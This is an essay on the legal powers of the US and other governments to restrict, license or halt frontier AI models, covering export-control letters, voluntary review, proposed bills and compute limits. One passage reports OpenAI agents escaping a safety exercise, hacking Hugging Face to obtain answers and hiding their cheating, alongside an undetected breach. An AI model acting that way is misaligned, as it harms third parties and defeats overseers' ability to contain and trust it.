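The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to require export licences. Under the department's rules, an export can also happen inside the United States. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, this counts as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

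Commerce can add a technology to its public control list, which takes time, or send an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and is normally confidential. It has often used such letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

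Lutnick relied on two legal provisions:

- The 2018 act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The act also expects officials to identify such technology through a process that includes public comment, which they had no time to do for two models launched three days earlier.
- Under the military-intelligence rule, Commerce can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking skills gave officials some factual basis for that worry. But the rule is about particular countries, and Lutnick's letter also stopped a nurse in Norway from using Fable.

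A company has fewer ways to challenge such a letter than an ordinary regulation. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge cannot overturn one merely because it was arbitrary or because officials skipped a procedural step. The company generally has to show that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

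Suppose the Norwegian nurse asks Fable to summarise a medical article. Her question goes to a server in the United States, where the model runs, and she receives a page of text. She never receives the model's weights, its design or the code that runs it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic has probably exported nothing. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. Commerce had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Mayer Brown adds that the department concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

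The government would probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer can run but people can barely follow. An expert can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, every chat should not count as an export just because someone might be able to copy a model's abilities. This argument is weaker for users abroad, because sending them controlled software is an export even in object code.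 But a user abroad does not receive a copy of Fable in any form.

Rozenshtein, who sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, thinks the government has a better case here, at least for part of what it did. Model weights are the clearest example of technology that Commerce could control. But if a model never leaves the lab's servers, controlling its weights would affect only foreign employees who can access them. It might even lock out the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

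The government could also treat some of a model's answers as technology. Commerce's definition includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote working attack code for someone in Moscow, Anthropic might have exported that code. This argument does not cover the nurse's summary. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

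The letter makes that defence harder. It imposed a licence requirement on the two models rather than on particular answers, and Mayer Brown points out that Commerce never identified the controlled items the models supposedly helped people develop.

Congress also seems to have doubted that Commerce had this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since lawmakers sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. Still, the bill and the department's past opinions together suggest that Lutnick probably had authority over foreign staff who handle the weights, and perhaps over attack code, but not over all use by all foreigners.

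Other laws would not have easily solved the problem. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act already supports sanctions on some cloud services for Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the export-control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could instead use a temporary category for newly controlled items, which would show every developer what level of ability concerns the government.

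On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable's answers were informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access and removed the main reason for a judge to rule. Federal courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the disputed order is gone, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. If officials withdraw each such order within a few weeks, they may be able to keep using a legally doubtful power without a court ever ruling on it.

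### OpenAI waits, and the rules stay secret

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone but the government had asked it not to. The administration approved a wide launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

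The public record includes a request to OpenAI but no order. The company may have thought extra testing was sensible for a model with strong hacking skills, and it called the limited launch a short-term step. But it had also just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only selected companies would know the details. Smaller labs were unhappy about this, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A small lab that has not seen the rules cannot tell its investors whether its next model will need a review or how long the review might take.

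The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered, who could read it, and whether participating labs could still share their models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticisms.

Officials have a good reason to keep their hacking tests secret. If they published them, labs could train models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. These risks do not explain why officials also have to hide the deadlines and who makes the decision.

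### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company agreed to set internal controls on its most advanced models, monitor them, hire independent auditors and have its board oversee the work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", meaning it has no legal force.

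Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the new term has the same legal definition as the old one for now, so it includes ordinary chatbots as well as the superhuman systems it usually describes. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to enact. If Congress adopts one, that definition could determine which companies later federal laws apply to.

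The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House created a task force, which adopted its charter in October and met the companies on 3 December. They agreed to the following timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, took from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, choose an outside auditor, and make public a plan and timetable for technical controls |
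| End of January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect, and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). An outside auditor might well notice problems that a lab's own staff have missed or prefer not to report. But the audits have no deadline, and nobody has explained what happens to a company that misses one. Each company also hires its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, but financial auditors follow detailed legal standards and can lose their licences for approving false figures.

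The accord does not let the government veto releases. To block one, officials would still have to rely on the voluntary review and on the labs' wish to avoid a repeat of what happened to Fable.

### Is this licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress claims that the export letter, the delay of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together already amount to a licensing system. OpenAI's experience fits that description well, because the company held back a finished model until officials agreed to a wide launch. Anthropic's fits less well, because it did not need a licence to launch Fable 5 and the government acted only after the launch.

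In some ways an ordinary licence would be better for the labs than the voluntary review. Regulators must follow a set procedure to withdraw a medicine's approval, which gives the drug company some security. A lab that completes the voluntary review has no such protection, and Commerce could send it another letter the next day.

The main argument against calling this licensing is that a lab can lawfully refuse a request, but refusing could be very expensive. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $184 million a day. Losing a third of its sales for 18 days would cost a company of that size about $1.1 billion in revenue, even if a judge later ruled in its favour. The largest labs are therefore likely to treat a request as an order, so the Center for American Progress's description is mostly right for them. It is harder to apply to smaller developers, because outsiders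 do not know whether the framework covers them.

Unwritten rules also make it easy to favour some people over others. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly letting the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election. A president could also hold back one lab's model while approving that of a rival, perhaps one in which his family has invested.

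These examples are hypothetical, but Anthropic has some grounds for suspicion. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated his earlier decision to expel the company from the Pentagon. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in that dispute, is now a vice chair of the task force overseeing the accord. But the government also delayed a model from OpenAI, and it let Fable 5 return in less than three weeks. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Because officials never published a standard or their evidence, nobody outside the talks can check whether they treated Anthropic fairly.

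### What a lawful shutdown power would need

Many critics of the June letter still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Days before Anthropic received the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" when outside assessors find unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to set standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

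The Center for American Progress and Maldonado make more detailed proposals, which differ from the government's practice in several ways:

| | June export letter | Voluntary review | Center for American Progress | Maldonado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for acting | None published | Classified hacking tests | Clear requirements set by Congress | Defined levels of ability and a common severity scale for jailbreaks |
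| Time limit | None | 30 days for the government's review, none for the trusted-partner stage | Temporary restrictions, length not given | Defined timelines, length not given |
| Disclosure | Confidential letter, later leaked | Framework unpublished | Mandatory disclosure of restrictions | Written notice to the company, with details of the flaw kept confidential |
| Review | Lawsuit on narrow grounds | No enforceable rights | Courts, and possibly a vote of Congress to overrule | An appeals process |

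Two bills before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts to deal with some of these issues, according to the Center for American Progress.

Maldonado would also have officials try milder measures before a shutdown. They would tell the lab about the jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair its safeguards. If that failed, they could block the dangerous type of answer or limit the model to vetted users. They would withdraw it completely only if there were a credible risk of catastrophe. The June dispute ended with limited access, as Mythos 5 came back for vetted institutions only. But the plan depends on having time to talk to the lab, and the government would need to act immediately if criminals were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals.

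Maldonado also proposes that officials should have to show that a model's dangerous ability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. This would prevent shutdowns that are pointless because users could switch to a model that no American authority can control. Applied strictly, though, the rule would let every lab excuse itself by pointing to another lab's model. A popular, easy-to-use model might also help many more attackers than an obscure one with the same ability.

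American food safety law includes a shutdown power that works quickly and still protects the company. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a recall of food that is likely to cause serious illness or death, but it must first let the company recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses and the agency orders it to stop selling, the company can have a hearing within two days. Assessing the danger of a jailbreak is harder than testing food for bacteria, so an AI law would probably need to allow more than two days.

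When a federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could likewise let officials suspend a model for up to 14 days, then require them to persuade a judge that the suspension should continue. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. Under such a rule, the government would have needed a court's approval to keep Fable 5 offline after 26 June.

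The First Amendment may require something similar for reviews before release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films. The Court held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove the case for a ban. If judges decide that a model's answers are protected speech, a mandatory review with no final deadline would be at serious risk of being struck down.

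Maldonado thinks any required testing of open-weight models should happen before publication, because nobody can recall published weights. To prevent dangerous open-weight models, a government would have to know about them while they were still in development, and under the voluntary review it would find out only if the developer chose to come forward.

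## Could a government halt the development of more capable AI?

Withdrawing a finished model leaves its developer free to train a stronger one. Congress could prevent that by banning new data centres, large training runs, certain kinds of research, or the release of new models. Each ban would leave some of a lab's work running:

| What the law stops | What continues |
|---|---|
| Building data centres | Training and sales on existing chips, and the search for more efficient methods |
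| Large training runs | Sales of existing models, smaller training runs, research |
| Research on more capable AI | Sales of existing models, and whatever researchers do in private |
| Release of new models | Training, and the lab's own use of its unreleased models |

A ban on releases alone might do little to slow progress, since a lab's engineers could use an unreleased model to build the next one. A ban on research would be the hardest to enforce. Officials can find a data centre from its electricity use, but they may struggle to detect a better training method while it is still only equations on a page.

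### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about twice that to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The labs would therefore have to stop training even models on the scale of GPT-4, though they could presumably keep selling existing ones.

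The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A president could lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that labs would have to give the department complete access to their data centres and computer systems. Inspectors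 could then look for dangerous abilities during training, but a spy inside the department might also gain access to every lab's model weights.

The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years. Sanders and Casar also promise a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published three weeks before introducing the bill.

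### Do current models already count as superintelligence?

In that early summary, AI counted as superintelligence if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The best current models arguably already meet this definition. They write software, answer legal questions and prove theorems better than most people can, and the summary did not specify whether "human" meant an average person or an expert. The department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which on this reading would include products that millions of people use every day.

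The bill as introduced seems to set a higher bar. Stan describes its first test as whether a system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Current models probably fail that test if they are compared with experts, because they still get many long projects wrong. Whether they beat an average person is less clear and depends on how officials divide human work into domains.

The second test is whether a system could plan and carry out an attack that destroys or disempowers humanity. Nobody has shown that a current model could do this, but officials could not safely test it directly. They would have to infer the answer from smaller experiments, such as testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

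A different clause is most likely to apply to current models. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

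There is also evidence of deception by AI agents. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the department applied the clause literally, it could ban much of what the labs now sell. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign the department should watch for.

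This uncertainty matters legally because the bill carries prison terms. Due process requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for being too vague. A lab also cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. Congress could reduce both problems by making it a crime to start a large training run without a permit and letting the department decide which finished models are too dangerous to keep.

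### Two narrower bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop data center construction instead of AI training. It covers any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with the powerful server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Fifteen House Democrats sponsored a matching bill in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

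Construction of data centres could resume only after Congress passed laws to require federal approval of AI products, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would also have to create union jobs, avoid raising electricity bills or harming the climate, and win the consent of affected communities. Even then, one of the new laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The moratorium could therefore last for many years after everyone agreed that AI was safe, if Congress could not agree on a requirement unrelated to safety, such as union jobs.

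The bill would not stop labs from training on the machines they already have. A 20-megawatt site can run roughly 14,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. Together they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks, and two gigawatts of the same chips could do so in about five hours. The ban covers "upgrading" existing sites, so labs could not install newer chips. The bill does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether labs could replace a broken chip with an identical one.

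The bill would also forbid exporting chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws on everything the bill lists, so the ban would cover allies such as Britain and Japan as well as rivals.

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces a much milder bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, about half a per cent of Anthropic's average daily sales in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that cooperated could release its model even if the tests went badly.

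Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence more narrowly than Sanders does. To qualify, a system must be able to work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. Their bill tells the department to develop options for Congress, including "potential nationalization", but does not ban such a system.

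| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Data Center Moratorium Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Superintelligence, and other advanced AI during the pause | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Releases by developers that refuse testing |
| Size limit | 10²⁵ operations for the pause | 20 megawatts, or any size if used for AI at scale | 10²⁶ operations |
| When it ends | The pause ends once the department has staff and rules; the ban is permanent | When Congress passes the required laws and ends it expressly | After seven years unless Congress renews it |
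| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison | None stated | At least $1 million a day |

### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

A lab can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, which makes compute a convenient basis for a legal limit. But a fixed limit prevents less and less as training methods improve. If methods become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at a limit of 10²⁵ operations achieves what once took

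10²⁵ × gᵗ operations

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which makes g about 2.8. At that rate, a run at the limit in two years would do as well as a run eight times as large does now. Epoch AI's range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, so the multiple could be anywhere from about three to 28.

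Progress has probably sped up since then. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text. It calculated that their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may account for some of the improvement, so this figure does not directly give a value for g. But if g has risen to 10, then after only two years a run at the limit would match one a hundred times as large.

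Officials could keep lowering the limit. Wilkins reports that the new department could adjust its definition of advanced AI as the technology improves. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution.

A falling limit on training compute would eventually apply to small companies and universities. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million hours on one H100 chip, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, the limit would have to fall 512-fold in six years to hold performance steady, and a run costing $27,000 at the same chip price would need a permit. A halt might slow the fall in required compute, because labs develop and test many new methods in large training runs.

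Limits on training compute also don't stop a lab from making an existing model more useful by letting it reason for longer or giving it better software tools. They are therefore better at delaying a big jump in ability than at keeping AI at its current level.

### Could a president act alone?

A president who wanted a halt without Congress would have to rely on a law written for another purpose.

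If a US president declared an emergency over a foreign threat, he could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block foreign investment in a lab or imports of AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The act would be hard to use against a training run by American staff on chips already in Texas. In 2020 judges blocked President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under the act because it exempts personal communications and informational materials.

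Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close "any facility or station for wire communication" during a war or a threat of war. The president could argue that a data centre is such a facility because it sends a model's responses to customers over cables. That argument is stronger for halting sales of a model than for halting its training, which involves no communication with customers.

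The Defense Production Act offers a closer precedent. In October 1950 officials used it to ban the construction of new bowling alleys, racetracks and other places of amusement, to save materials for defence. A president could stop new data centres to save electrical equipment for military bases. But he would have to show that the military needed the equipment, and any speech he gave about the dangers of superintelligence would suggest that he had a different reason.

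Recent Supreme Court rulings make all of these routes risky. In 2021 the Court ended a national moratorium on evictions that health officials had imposed under a 1944 law. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it ruled that the emergency powers act did not authorise Trump's tariffs. The act lets a president "prohibit" transactions, so a ban would fit its wording better than a tariff did, but the major questions doctrine would be a serious obstacle to stopping an industry worth trillions of dollars. The Court might defer more to a president who could show that an attack was imminent. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks before the Court ruled against him, and a president acting alone could perhaps halt AI for a similar time.

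Congress could impose a much longer halt, and might not have to compensate the labs. During the Second World War, the government closed most gold mines so that miners would work in copper mines. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken the mines for its own use. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, which would have required compensation. The labs would have a better claim to compensation for a permanent ban, though they could still earn money from their existing models.

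### The free speech objection

A law against publishing AI research would face a serious First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a government licence to publish his encryption code. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas and that officials had too much discretion over licences. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in the meantime. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

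Courts also let the government regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. Model weights resemble that program more than Bernstein's code, because people use them to run a model and cannot read them to learn its developer's ideas.

A limit on large training runs would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if Congress justified it well. Training is further from speech than publishing is, since it mainly consumes chips and electricity. The labs could reply that a government can silence a newspaper by restricting its paper, citing a 1983 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper. But that tax singled out the press without a good reason, whereas a compute limit would target dangerous abilities. In *TikTok v. Garland*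 (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The justices accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, a reason unrelated to what people said on the app.

In 1979, the US government came the closest it has come to banning the publication of dangerous science. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication because he feared it could help another country build a bomb sooner. Six months later, the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

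The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Congress could write a similar law for AI. Without one, officials generally cannot classify research that the government neither owns nor controls.

Such a law would be harder to enforce for AI because thousands of researchers in many countries publish papers on it, whereas few people outside governments have ever worked on bomb designs. Even for nuclear weapons, secrecy would have achieved much less if anyone could have bought enriched uranium. Controls on chips are the nearest AI equivalent to controls on uranium, and they raise fewer free speech problems than controls on papers.

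### A lawsuit and a request

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm in San Francisco. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

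California's main law on such practices lets a judge order a company to stop, but a private group can sue only if it has lost money or property. The state's highest court ruled in 2023 that a group can meet this requirement by diverting staff to deal with the practice, so Public Citizen may be able to sue. It will be harder to persuade a judge to halt an industry over a disaster that has not happened, especially while Congress is considering bills on the same question.

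A lawsuit has delayed risky research before. In 1984 a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying genetically altered bacteria on potato plants, and the test did not take place until 1987. The plaintiffs succeeded because a federal agency had approved the test without a proper environmental review. No agency has to approve a training run, so a group such as Public Citizen has no such approval to challenge.

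The government can also ask a lab to stop. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it.

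The labs had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

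Requests to pause research work best when the researchers share the worry. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists held off until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. No trillion-dollar companies depended on those experiments, which probably made a pause easier than it would be in AI.

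### Should a government halt development?

Supporters of a halt argue that the labs have already lost control of some of their systems. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover a breach in July, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A critic could reply that the breach calls for better containment and faster monitoring rather than a halt. Those measures may be enough for current models, but a more capable system could do far more damage in two weeks.

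Sanders's office also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. A law would take that decision away from companies that lose money by stopping, and would protect a cautious lab from losing customers to a less cautious American rival. The data-centre bill cites Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying they would support slowing down if others did too.

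Some AI workers also want a legal halt. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Employees like Scholz know the technology firsthand and have little to gain from exaggerating its dangers, though those who endorsed Sanders's bill may not be typical of their colleagues.

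Opponents worry about lost benefits. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but some of these may need models larger than the pause would allow. If a two-year halt delayed a treatment that saves 50,000 lives a year, 100,000 people would die whom it could have saved. But a halt that reduced the chance of a disaster killing a billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save a million lives on average. The case for a halt therefore depends mainly on whether it would reduce the risk.

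A pause might not halt development if chips and training methods kept improving while it lasted. Labs could then make a sudden jump when it ended, leaving safety researchers less time to study each stage. Stopping data-centre construction at the same time would make the jump smaller, so the two Sanders bills would work better together than separately. Safety researchers could use the pause to study existing models, which they still understand poorly, but not dangers that appear only in stronger ones.

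Another objection is that a halt in one country would let foreign developers catch up. Sanders responds by proposing an agreement with China, which he compares to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and his bill would direct American officials to seek one.

Even some people who want stricter rules think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Congress could moderate the bill by setting conditions for ending the ban. The data-centre bill quotes a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, which would keep superintelligence prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and "strong public buy-in". Those conditions would give researchers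 a goal, whereas a permanent ban would stay in force even if they learned how to build superintelligence safely, unless Congress repealed it.

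## What powers do China, the European Union and other governments have?

Governments outside the United States usually have to deal with the leading labs as foreign companies. China is the main exception, because it has strong labs of its own and can give them orders. The European Union can fine American labs or keep their models out of a market of about 450 million people. Smaller countries have little to bargain with unless they make something the labs need.

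### How China controls its AI companies

Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with China's internet regulator before offering them to the public. This is legally a filing rather than a licence, but a company cannot launch until officials accept it. Under a 2024 testing standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The rules do not cover models that a lab uses only internally or offers only abroad, so they do not limit how capable a model may become.

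The state also buys small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. An arm of the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Like the US government's golden share in US Steel, these stakes give officials influence at almost no cost.

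Chinese officials often simply tell companies what to do. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Companies have good reason to obey because the state also influences their registrations, government contracts and access to computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it leaves Beijing with little need to nationalise a lab.

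In 2020, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, after its founder challenged officials. Ant was about to raise roughly $34 billion in what would have been the largest share offering in history. On 24 October the founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the suspension came the next day, two days before trading was due to start. The regulators also had reason to worry about Ant's lending, because it arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. A share buyback that year valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its valuation in the planned 2020 offering.

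### Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus

In 2026 China forced Meta to give up Manus, an AI company that had already left the country. Manus makes an agent that browses the web and writes reports. It relies on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier lab. Manus closed its Chinese offices in 2025, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency then ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

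Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August, Manus said it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the period after the sale.

Beijing could put pressure on both companies, even though Meta is American and Manus was Singaporean. Manus's founders are Chinese, and the company developed its product in China. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but businesses there spent about $18 billion on Meta advertising in 2024, around nine times what Meta paid for Manus. That revenue may have made Meta more willing to accept the order.

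China also tries to keep AI researchers from leaving or sharing what they know. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of the Chinese lab DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. An American president would need new legal authority to impose such travel restrictions on ordinary lab staff.

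These powers could still damage the labs. The Cairo Review warns of gradual "over-steering", in which officials make so many demands that talented researchers leave and the rest take fewer risks. The Manus case may also lead the next group of Chinese founders to set up abroad from the start.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act requires every company that develops general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them and have a copyright policy. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also assess and reduce serious dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

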